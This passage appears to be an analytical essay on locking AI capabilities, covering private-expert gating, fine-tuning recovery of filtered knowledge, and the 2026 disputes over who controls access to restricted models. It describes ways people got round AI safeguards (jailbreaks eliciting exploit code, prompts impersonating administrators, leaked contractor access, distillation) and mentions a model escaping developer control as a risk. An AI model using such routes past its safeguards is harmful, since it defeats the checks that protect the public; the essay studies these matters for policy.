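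A better test would lock a skill such as Spanish and fine-tune the public arrangement on a small amount of Spanish text. If the public arrangement learned Spanish faster than a similar model that had never seen the language, the hidden ability would be helping. If both learned at the same rate, the locked skill would be close to truly absent, though an attacker could still teach the model Spanish through ordinary training.

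A leaked key would be a more immediate problem. Anyone with the published weights could use it, and the vendor couldn't revoke it. The vendor could use a new key in its next model, but the leaked key would still unlock the old one.

### Private experts: choosing what runs

Some layers of a *mixture-of-experts* model contain many small networks, called experts, and a *router* chooses a few of them to process each token. *Policy-Masked Private Experts* (Huang and Singh, 2026) used this structure to add restricted abilities to a finished model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. They froze the model and trained 16 private experts in each of two layers to make it better at using software tools.

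The provider's software checks a customer's permission before the router chooses experts. An approved request can reach only the private experts in those two layers, and any other request can reach only the original ones. Nothing in the prompt can change this. If the permission is missing or badly formatted, the software treats the request as unapproved.

Huang and Singh tested the gate with 64 scenarios, including prompts that impersonated an administrator and batches that mixed approved and unapproved requests. No private expert ran during the 96 requests that the gate should have refused. They also tried switching an ordinary adapter on and off by permission, but parts of it still ran 1,225 times during requests that should have excluded it.

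Even if users can't bypass the lock, the private experts behind it may add little ability. On one test of tool use, they raised the model's score from 50.7% to 72.0%. On another, adding them barely changed the score, from 15.0% to 14.4%.

Huang and Singh don't claim to have removed any knowledge from the public model, which may already be able to do some of the same work. They also assume that nobody outside the provider can alter the weights or software, so their design is a way to control a hosted model. They didn't test it against fine-tuning by users. A vendor could publish the original model and withhold the private experts, but users could still try to train equivalent experts themselves.

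### The fine-tuning results compared

The table compares the designs, but the amounts of text are not a ranking, because the models, subjects and definitions of recovery were different.

| Design | Model and subject | Result of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering (O'Brien and colleagues) | 6.9 billion weights, hazardous biology | Resisted for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens |
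| Filtering of protein data (Maiwald and colleagues) | 3 billion weights, viral proteins | Performance returned for $47 to $79 |
| Document filtering (Glarou and Jaggi) | 1 billion weights, medicine | Predictions recovered after 0.10 million tokens, or 2.09 million with active suppression |
| Gradient routing (Shilov and colleagues) | 254 million weights, biology | Predictions recovered after 92 million tokens, about the same as with filtering |
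| GRAM (Roland and colleagues) | 800 million weights, four subjects | Resisted 0.5 million tokens about as well as filtering |
| Tiered Language Model (El Feghali and colleagues) | 180 million weights, invented facts | Half the facts didn't reveal the other half |
| Private experts (Huang and Singh) | 30 billion weights, use of tools | Not tested |

The evidence is strongest for filtering and gradient routing, which researchers have tested until the missing performance came back. Recovery usually took longer than it did after unlearning, sometimes much longer. GRAM probably offers similar protection, since its results were close to those of filtering in every comparison, but confirming that would require a much larger fine-tuning test. The evidence for Tiered Language Models is weaker because the test did not include the kind of ability that fine-tuning restores most easily.

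### When harmful and useful knowledge overlap

All these designs require someone to decide which knowledge to restrict. A strict filter removes a lot of harmless material. Shilov and colleagues note that when the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous.

Suppressing one subject also harms performance on neighbouring subjects, even when the labels are good. When Glarou and Jaggi suppressed medicine in their largest model, its error on biology questions rose by about a seventh as much as its error on medical ones. The suppression was fairly selective, but the increase for biology was still nearly four times the increase for general questions. Roland and colleagues warn that if restricted and useful abilities overlap substantially, no method may be able to separate them cleanly.

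GRAM's cybersecurity module shows how a module can cover both too much and too little. Its training text included papers on computer networks and operating systems as well as security and cryptography, so a customer without the module could lose some help with running an ordinary office network. Meanwhile, the core learned general programming from 2.4 billion tokens of code, and programming is a large part of writing an attack. Roland and colleagues measured how well the model predicted cybersecurity papers, not whether it could break into a computer, so their results don't show how much of that ability stayed in the core.

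## How locks are got round

Fine-tuning gets round a lock by changing the product. The public record includes at least four other ways, and in most of them the lock works as designed. People give false evidence to unlock an ability, use someone else's unlock key, benefit from a vendor's mistake, or get the same ability from another product.

### False evidence

Relay services get round AI companies' regional bans by making a user in Beijing appear to be somewhere else. *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) gives a different figure, "over 10,800", in its summary. The scale is therefore uncertain, but either figure suggests an industry rather than a few individuals.

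Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic accused Chinese AI companies of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to send their own customers' prompts to Claude, then passing off the answers as their own. Anthropic said this exposed sensitive military and government data. If the allegation is true, customers who thought they were using a Chinese model were sending sensitive data to an American company.

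False evidence can trigger a lock as well as release it. In 2016, phones near the Kremlin often showed their location as Vnukovo airport, about 30 km away. Somebody was apparently broadcasting false satellite signals. A popular explanation was that the signals were meant to stop drones from flying, since a geofenced drone won't take off if its navigation system places it beside a runway.

### A valid key in the wrong hands

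HDCP, a copy-protection system that Intel developed, encrypts video on its way from a disc player to a television. Each licensed device has its own secret keys, and if one device's keys leak, the licensing body can blacklist them. In September 2010 someone anonymously published the master key, from which anyone can generate valid keys for an unlicensed device. Intel confirmed within days that the master key was genuine.

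The leak affected every device that used that version of HDCP. Blacklisting became nearly useless, because anyone could generate another set of keys, and replacing the master key would have cut off equipment that people already owned. Researchers had warned in 2001 that someone could work out the master key from the keys of about 40 devices, so the leak didn't necessarily come from inside Intel. The damage to film studios seems to have been small, because people could already copy films straight from the discs.

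With hosted AI models, people usually share an account rather than a secret number. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* describes a Beijing office building where, according to one occupant, six of the roughly 30 tenants sell Chinese customers access to Claude. 안 (2026) writes in *중국의 토큰 그레이마켓...미국AI 정가 10%에 판매*, a Korean column about the same trade, that resold American models cost about 10% of the official price.

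### Unauthorised users of Claude Mythos

The best-documented case of unauthorised access to a restricted AI model began on the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing in April 2026. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reports that a handful of people in a private online forum got into Claude Mythos Preview that day and had used it regularly since. Bloomberg relied on one anonymous person and documents it had seen.

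*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) explains that the group combined one member's job at an Anthropic contractor with information from an earlier leak at another company. A valid permission had therefore reached people Anthropic hadn't approved. They reportedly hadn't used the model for cyberattacks, but they still had access about two weeks after the launch.

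Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a contractor's systems. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, Anthropic had found no evidence that its core systems were affected. It neither confirmed nor denied the access.

David Lindner, a security executive interviewed by Quiroz-Gutierrez, thought a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. He also concluded that China must already have got in, which is speculation. Anthropic could revoke access immediately, but only once it knew that the group had it.

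### Altered drone software

By 2017 some owners of DJI drones were altering the software to remove no-fly zones and height limits, and a Russian company sold ready-made modifications for a few hundred dollars. DJI released updates that fixed the flaws that allowed this, but it couldn't update a drone whose owner kept it offline.

Most people who altered their drones probably caused no harm, but not all were just curious. On 30 November 2024 a man flew a drone nearly a mile above Vandenberg Space Force Base in California for about an hour. Prosecutors said he had exchanged messages about hacking the drone to fly higher than it otherwise could. He later pleaded guilty to violating national defence airspace.

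Armies have altered drones on a much larger scale. DJI suspended business in Russia and Ukraine in April 2022, but both sides kept buying its drones through other channels. The developers of one Russian version of its drone software have reportedly claimed about 200,000 installations. Soldiers who used this version escaped DJI's control but depended on another central supplier, whose distribution servers were reportedly disrupted by hackers in July 2025.

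The geofence failed to restrain an army, but that is little evidence of how well it worked on careless beginners. The comparison is more worrying for open-weight AI models, whose developers do want to stop determined people but, like DJI, can't force an update onto a private copy.

### Nvidia undoes its own lock

In early 2021 gamers struggled to find graphics cards, partly because people were buying them in bulk to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. That February, Nvidia launched the GeForce RTX 3060 with a limiter that detected Ethereum mining and roughly halved its speed. Nvidia said the limiter would not be easy to remove because the chip, the card's built-in firmware and the *driver* (the software that lets a computer use the card) all took part in a secure check.

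About three weeks later, Nvidia released a test version of the driver that accidentally included internal development code and restored full mining speed on some computers. The driver was Nvidia's own, so it passed a check designed to reject outsiders' software.

Nvidia withdrew the driver, but people had already saved copies. A card running one didn't need to contact Nvidia for permission, so the company could do little about cards it had already sold. It gave later cards a revised limiter, which outsiders gradually defeated over the following year or so. The limiter stopped mattering in September 2022, when Ethereum switched to a system that doesn't use mining.

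The mistake caused Nvidia some embarrassment and gave miners a few more useful cards. A similar mistake by an AI developer, such as accidentally publishing a withheld module or the key to a Tiered Language Model, would be harder to tolerate, because people could copy these small files before the developer withdrew them.

### Copying the ability through a model's answers

People can also get around a lock by finding the ability elsewhere. Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, can give the trained model that ability without anyone obtaining the original's weights.

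In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The report names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies allege that the companies have extracted billions of tokens over millions of requests since at least late 2024, and that the Chinese government probably knew. They call distillation the core of the companies' strategy.

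Some details are hard to reconcile with the models' release dates. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but neither was on sale until after mid-2025. They also say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 came out in June 2026 and was offline from 12 June to 1 July, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Fable 5 was therefore publicly available for less than four weeks before Kimi K3 came out, which could be enough for some late fine-tuning but not for Fable 5 to shape most of the training. These problems are a reason to treat the list of models with caution, but they don't refute the general accusation.

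China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless and without legal basis. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson described distillation as a common and neutral technique, said some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acted. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, a translation of an earlier statement about Kimi K3, points out in its introduction that the ministry denied Chinese companies had distilled American models while also arguing that distillation was widespread in both countries.

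A Reuters investigation from November 2026 supports part of each side's case, showing that Chinese researchers have trained models on US models' answers and that at least some of them saw no need to hide it. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, and AsiaOne published the findings in *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In one openly published project from 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turned them into 10,750 bilingual training examples for one of Alibaba's models.

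How much distillation has helped Chinese models is disputed. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason they have narrowed the gap with American models. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The best evidence would come from training the same model with and without the American models' answers, but neither side has published such a test. Reuters notes that distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model can do or remove the need for powerful computers.

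How well a capability gate withstands distillation depends largely on which answers the copier can see. If Claude refuses to write exploits for ordinary accounts, a copier with such an account can't collect exploits to train on. But the copier can still collect ordinary programming answers, and a model trained on them may get better at writing exploits without inheriting Claude's restrictions. Distillation is therefore a greater concern when the locked ability is close to one the provider sells to everybody.

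NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that American companies subtly worsen their answers to suspected distillers. This would work like a password lock that gives poor answers instead of refusing. It could waste a distiller's money, but customers whom the provider wrongly suspected would also get worse answers, with no error message to report.

### What the law adds to a weak lock

Breaking a digital lock can be illegal in the United States, even for the product's owner. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 bans circumventing technical measures that control access to a copyrighted work, such as a film or a computer program, and separately bans making or selling tools to do so. A copyright owner can claim between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention, and somebody who breaks the law wilfully for profit faces up to five years in prison for a first offence.

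A lock doesn't have to be strong to get legal protection. In *Universal City Studios v. Reimerdes*, a 2000 case about DVDs, the defendants argued that the discs' encryption was too weak to count as effective. The judge disagreed, because a law that covered only unbroken locks would protect only the owners who didn't need it. The lock must still be a real barrier. In 2004 an appeals court ruled that Lexmark's check on printer cartridges did not control access to a program inside the printer, because anyone who bought the printer could read the program directly from its memory.

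The ban therefore adds the most protection when the people breaking the lock have a business to lose. Few shops will sell an illegal tool, and after the HDCP leak Intel warned that it would take legal action against anyone who built a device with the master key. The law does much less against anonymous people, foreign armies or information that has already spread. In spring 2007 the organisation behind the copy protection on Blu-ray and HD DVD discs sent legal notices to websites that had published one of its keys. Annoyed users reposted it, and the number of pages Google found with the key rose from about 9,400 to nearly 300,000 overnight.

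Section 1201 can also stop people from doing useful things, so every three years the Librarian of Congress can exempt particular uses. The exemptions from October 2024 let owners get past locks to repair vehicles, tractors and commercial kitchen equipment, among other things, and let researchers look for security flaws in good faith. But these exemptions cover only the act of getting past a lock. A company that sells farmers a tool for unlocking their tractors may still be breaking the law, even if the farmers are allowed to unlock them for repairs.

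Section 1201's effect on AI models is less clear. In 2024 the US Copyright Office rejected a proposed exemption for researchers who test AI models for bias and other harmful behaviour, largely because the researchers' main obstacle was the companies' control over accounts rather than section 1201. Before applying the section to published weights, courts would have to decide whether numbers produced by a training algorithm can be copyrighted. Distillation is not illegal in itself, as AsiaOne notes, so American companies rely mainly on terms of use that restrict training competing models.

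A vendor can give researchers permission without waiting for an exemption. Anthropic runs a public programme that invites security researchers to report ways past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Such permission is worthwhile for a safety lock because the vendor needs to hear about a weakness before an attacker finds it, and a researcher who fears a lawsuit may keep quiet.

### How much leakage counts as failure?

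In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals away from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic understood the reason to be a *jailbreak*, a way of getting a model to do something its safeguards should block. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said the demonstration it had reviewed uncovered a few minor flaws, all previously known, that other public models could find without any jailbreak.

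Anthropic argued that a narrow jailbreak, which works only in specific circumstances, shouldn't lead to the recall of a model with hundreds of millions of users. It worried more about a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of abilities. It didn't expect to prevent every jailbreak, but aimed to keep them narrow or very expensive to find, and to watch for successful ones and shut them down. For this reason, it required customers to let it keep their Fable data for 30 days.

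This standard is reasonable, but Anthropic had an obvious interest in a lenient one and was judging evidence about its own product. It had some outside support. *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Winnipeg Free Press, 2026) reports that more than 100 cybersecurity experts and leaders told the government that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". The same article quotes Senator Mark Warner's account of a government test in which Mythos broke into almost all of America's classified systems within hours. Both could be true, since another model might have done the same. But if no other model could, a broad breach of Mythos would be much more serious than a minor jailbreak of Fable.

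Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) records that the government lifted the controls on 30 June. The models returned the next day. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a new classifier blocked the jailbreak that led to the controls in over 99% of cases. That figure covers only one technique, so it doesn't measure how hard it would be to find another.

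Anthropic also proposed a severity scale so that companies and governments could discuss jailbreaks in the same terms. According to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards*, the scale has five levels, from informational to critical, and measures how much ability a jailbreak adds, how wide a range of tasks it covers, how easily somebody could turn it into an attack, and how easily other people could discover it.

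The scale is better than counting breaches because a narrow jailbreak may do no harm, while one copy of a dangerous model's weights could be enough for a disaster. Counting makes sense mainly for locks on paid features or against common scams.

For most locks, though, it is more useful to measure how much the people the vendor wants to stop would have to pay to get round them. A few hundred dollars for altered drone software is enough to put off a beginner who only wanted to photograph an airport, but not an army. The driver Nvidia released by accident cost miners nothing. By this measure, the regional ban on Claude has done badly against ordinary users in China, who can reportedly buy resold access for about a tenth of the official price. That price doesn't show what a criminal would have to pay to get through the stricter checks on Anthropic's higher access tiers.

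## Who should hold the override

Someone has to decide when a lock opens, even if nobody can bypass it. DJI, Microsoft and the AI companies mostly made those decisions themselves, and the complaints came mainly from their own customers. The choice of key holder became a political question in June 2026, when the US government intervened in who could use the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

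### Four different powers

People often talk about control of a lock as a single thing, but it combines four powers that different parties can hold:

- **Setting the rule** means deciding which abilities to lock and who qualifies for them.
- **Issuing keys** means applying the rule to each applicant.
- **Granting exceptions** means letting somebody in, or keeping somebody out, against the rule.
- **Shutting everyone out** means turning the ability off even for people with valid keys.

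DJI held all four over its drones until it gave them up. They are split in Anthropic's strictest cybersecurity tier, where the company sets the rule but decides on each new applicant jointly with the US government.

Each power requires different strengths from whoever holds it. A rule affects everyone and can take months to write, so the public's acceptance of the rule-maker's authority matters a lot. Issuing keys takes a large staff who can tell a real security firm from a fake one. Granting exceptions requires someone who is available at any hour. Shutting everyone out also requires speed, but a mistaken shutdown affects every customer at once, while a mistaken exception usually involves only one customer at first.

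### The restrictions of June and July 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which directed agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would then decide which models counted as "covered frontier models".

The order gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for these models. A developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to other trusted partners, and the developer and the government would choose those partners together. Under the order, none of this could be read as authorizing a mandatory licence. On paper, the government gained a say in who received early access, if the developer agreed, but no new power to deny anyone access.

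Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, before the framework existed. They were the same underlying model, but Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted organisations with fewer safeguards.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order barring foreign nationals from both models. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own non-citizen staff. This resembles the deemed-export rule for weapons blueprints, but the law firm Greenberg Traurig described it as the first known US use of export controls of this kind. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. A restriction on some users may therefore shut out all of them if the vendor can't check whom it applies to.

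Mythos 5 partly returned on 26 June. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) quotes a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowing its release to "certain trusted partners". The letter didn't mention any change for Fable 5, so the version with fewer safeguards came back first. This order makes some sense because access to Mythos 5 depended on a short list of known organisations, while Fable 5 depended on safeguards that the government had stopped trusting.

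OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol the same day, to roughly 20 customers. The administration had approved them, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). In its announcement, OpenAI said only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. The company complied but objected that this kind of process shouldn't "become the long-term default". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news". The administration cleared a broad release on 8 July.

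The Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic on 30 June, and access to both models returned on 1 July. The department dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to major new models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research.

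The settlement also had drawbacks for customers. The new classifier that blocked the reported jailbreak flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding. The "full" restoration didn't yet include everyone waiting for Mythos 5, because Anthropic was still negotiating access for more partners in the United States and abroad.

### Did the government have good reasons?

Administration officials gave two reasons for the export controls. They told Fox Business (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*) that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to access Fable 5's full hacking abilities. A senior official also accused Anthropic of "recklessness", saying it hadn't taken the request to fix the problem seriously enough.

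A source close to Anthropic disputed this. The source said that the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that the company had never refused to fix anything. The two sides also disagreed about whether the government had been able to reach Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The official said the company claimed he was at a wellness retreat. The source denied that there was a retreat and said executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

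The claim about the model is easier to test. Anthropic said Amazon's technique led Fable 5 to find several flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5, and all eight completed it. It also said that researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre agreed that Fable 5's safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

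Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who now works for an AI security company, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks that other public models, including Chinese ones, didn't already pose. He said "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the order. In ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026), he added that if the administration wanted to beat China, the order was "about the dumbest thing they could possibly do".

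Stamos can't speak for a whole industry, and most of the test results come from Anthropic. Still, the order contained no details of the danger, and the public evidence points to a minor jailbreak. The government has a better argument for a short pause. On that Friday nobody could be sure how far the technique reached, so taking the model offline briefly while experts checked would have been a sensible precaution. Keeping Fable 5 offline for almost three weeks is much harder to justify if the checks showed that rival models could do the same things.

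### A licence in all but name?

By October the government still hadn't published its voluntary framework. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, an analysis for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

Conner had already argued in August, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, that the government was in effect licensing new models. No single step amounted to a licence, but OpenAI received its request two weeks after the government had forced a competitor's models offline. OpenAI therefore knew what might happen if it refused, and a threat like that can make a company treat a request as an order.

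Conner worries about what a president could do with this power in secret. The administration could give the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the Democrats, or hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor the president's family had invested in. Conner doesn't claim that either has happened, and he accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with public disclosure and a right to go to court.

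The Center for American Progress is a left-leaning think tank and strongly critical of Trump, but a contributor to the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached a similar conclusion, calling the programme an involuntary approval system. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained of "No law. No process. No oversight."

A defender of the administration could reply that nobody has to obey an unlawful demand. The legal site Just Security argues that the government couldn't impose advance approval without backing from Congress, and that the courts would quickly stop an attempt. That may be right, but a company still has to decide whether suing is worthwhile. Anthropic got its models back in under three weeks by negotiating, whereas its lawsuit against the Defense Department, in a separate dispute, began in March and didn't produce a ruling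 on its main claims until August.

### The case for the vendor

The argument for leaving all four powers with the vendor goes roughly like this:

1. Whoever controls a lock should understand what it restricts.
2. The vendor has spent the most time testing the product.
3. Some dangers need a response within hours, and a vendor that hosts its model can change it immediately.
4. The vendor loses customers if the lock is too strict and its reputation if the lock is too weak, so it has reasons to get the balance right.

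The second premise is mostly true, but outsiders can notice what the vendor missed. Anthropic and its partners had tested Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours before release, and Amazon's researchers found a gap within days. A vendor that knows its product well may also still know little about a customer's emergency or a secret foreign threat.

The fourth premise is the weakest. If a criminal uses an AI model to attack a hospital, the patients suffer most, and they may never have bought anything from the vendor. The vendor receives all the revenue from a sale but bears only part of the harm. The value of a good reputation narrows this gap, but competition can widen it again. When Anthropic amended its core safety principle as competition grew, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, said the company was dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used for marketing.

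A vendor can also use its power in ways that customers can't see. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that Anthropic gave up one such practice two days after launching Fable 5. It promised to notify people whenever it refused or downgraded a request on national security grounds. Most regulators move more slowly than that, but customers can't complain about a hidden restriction until they know it exists.

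There is a good case for having the vendor issue keys and close a lock in an emergency, but a much weaker one for letting the vendor alone decide which risks the public should accept.

### The case for a government

A government can claim to represent people whose interests the vendor's accounts leave out. Voters can remove it, and a court can make it explain its decisions. It may have intelligence about attackers that no company has. It can also apply one rule to every vendor, so that a careful company doesn't lose customers to a careless one.

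Anthropic accepted much of this argument even as it protested the June order. It said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, as long as the law set out a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

The argument rests on a public mandate, which weakens when officials act without a clear law or published reasons, because voters can't judge a decision without knowing what it was based on. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico, as quoted by PYMNTS, that the administration hadn't hired the experts it needed and had ended up with an "opaque, almost vibes-based system".

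Officials may also use a safety power for other ends. Because a developer earns nothing from a model that is waiting for approval, the government can demand concessions that have little to do with safety, such as changes to how it answers political questions. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, fears that this could become a tool for restricting speech. *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, an article in Transformer, suggests that the June order may have been part of a feud, since the administration was already fighting Anthropic over military contracts.

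The evidence for that suspicion is mixed. Anthropic received a formal order, while OpenAI, which got on better with the administration, received a request. But Anthropic had already released its models and OpenAI hadn't, so an order to OpenAI would have had less to stop. The administration also restricted OpenAI within two weeks, which suggests it was worried about more than one company. Secrecy makes it hard to tell a safety decision from a punishment, which is a problem even if this decision was made in good faith.

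Foreign customers have a further objection. A hospital in Lyon may rely on an American model as much as one in Boston does, but its patients can't vote in American elections.

### The case for the buyer, and the quarrel over military use

The buyer usually knows most about why it needs an ability and suffers first if the ability is missing. An army under attack or a hospital with failing computers can't wait for a review. The law already holds buyers responsible for what they do with most products, and DJI relied on this when it handed the decision back to pilots.

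The obvious objection to giving every buyer an override is that the lock exists because some buyers are dangerous. If they could all override it, the lock would work like an owner's password, restricting other people but not the buyer. A supporter could reply that only trustworthy buyers should have the override, such as public bodies that answer to courts and parliaments. The US Defense Department would seem a natural candidate, and in 2026 it fought Anthropic over a very similar question.

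The Defense Department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. After talks broke down, Trump ordered federal agencies to sever ties with the company. In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled it a supply-chain risk, a designation that restricts whom the government and its contractors can buy from.

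*Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) describes two lawsuits by Anthropic. The company filed one directly in a federal appeals court in Washington under a 2018 law on government purchasing. It filed the other in San Francisco, claiming that the government was shutting it out for disagreeing with the administration.

In late March the San Francisco judge temporarily blocked the government, rejecting what she called an "Orwellian" reading of the law, as SiliconANGLE reports in *Appeals court rejects Anthropic’s bid to block Pentagon blacklisting* (2026). But on 8 April the Washington court refused to suspend the designation it was reviewing. According to MeriTalk, this meant Anthropic couldn't have Defense Department contracts, but other agencies could still use Claude, and so could defence contractors outside their Pentagon work. In August Anthropic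 won a ruling against the blacklist. Axios expected the government to appeal, and the Washington case was separate.

The dispute was over who set the rule. The department already had Claude, so it didn't need a key. It objected to a private company deciding which lawful military operations the company's software could support. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company".

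Blanche's principle is reasonable up to a point, since few people would want a software company to be able to veto a lawful order in the middle of a battle. But Anthropic stated its limits in advance, and the department could have bought a different model. "All lawful purposes" is also a less reassuring limit when the buyer helps to interpret the law, much of the buyer's work is secret, and legislators have had little time to consider autonomous weapons.

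Refusing to buy was therefore a fair response to Anthropic's terms. Penalising the company with a label meant for security threats is harder to defend, because other vendors will learn that it is dangerous to set any limits for this customer. The episode also shows why a government should not be treated as an ordinary buyer, since few buyers can respond to a disagreement over terms by barring other companies from using the product in their work.

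### Two keys, escrow and courts

Each holder has serious weaknesses. A two-key system, in which the vendor and the government must both agree before a lock opens, would approve fewer dangerous applicants than either holder alone, but it would also reject more honest ones. Suppose each holder wrongly approves 10% of dangerous applicants and wrongly rejects 10% of honest ones, and their mistakes are independent. Together they would approve 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the dangerous applicants and reject 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19% of the honest ones.

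Each reviewer may relax because the other is checking, as happened with the guards of nuclear weapons, so the gain in safety would probably be smaller than in theory. Requiring two keys makes most sense for unlocking a few very dangerous abilities. It works poorly for emergency shutdowns, because one slow or stubborn party could keep a dangerous ability unlocked.

*Escrow* means leaving something with a neutral third party, who releases it when stated conditions are met. For licensed software, the vendor could leave an unlock code or a final version without the lock. For a hosted AI model, the third party would need the weights, the safeguards and enough computers to run them, and its copy would give thieves a second target.

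Courts can hold both companies and governments to a rule, but preparing a case and hearing both sides takes time. Judges may also defer to the government on national security, and a right to go to court does little good if the judge won't examine the facts. At a hearing in May on Anthropic's supply-chain case, two of the three judges questioned whether they could legally second-guess Hegseth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

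### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic's own proposal would give the courts a central role. Politico published a confidential draft on 16 October 2026, which the company had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, describes when the government could block a model's release or use:

- The risk must be foreseeable and imminent.
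- It must involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury for more than 50 people.
- It must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control.

The Commerce Department would have to prove this to a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend a model. Hashim (2026) adds in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department. The hearing in May helps explain why Anthropic wanted that wording.

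If Anthropic's account of the jailbreak is right, the June order would almost certainly have failed this test. That counts in the bill's favour for anyone who thinks the order was a mistake. The bill's critics worry about the opposite mistake, that the government couldn't stop a dangerous model in time.

Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the judge must consider how a block would harm the developer, its users and the public. The draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. If a block would cost $100 million and a disaster would cost $10 billion, the block is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than one percentage point. A judge who considers only the $100 million will block too rarely. No judge would ignore the risk completely, because the government would already have had to prove that it was catastrophic, but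 the draft could easily have listed both harms.

The word "imminent" may be a bigger obstacle. Somebody who learns from a model how to make a biological weapon might need months to produce it. By the time an attack is clearly imminent, that person already has the instructions, and blocking the model would achieve little.

The draft also relies on outside evaluators to check developers' models. The evaluators would have to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent risk within 72 hours. But they could certify themselves, and the developer could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome checks. The main rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, would set standards for evaluators. Trahan introduced it with the Republican Jay Obernolte in July.

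The draft would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risks, so Calvin argued that it would probably make a dangerous model harder to block than it is now.

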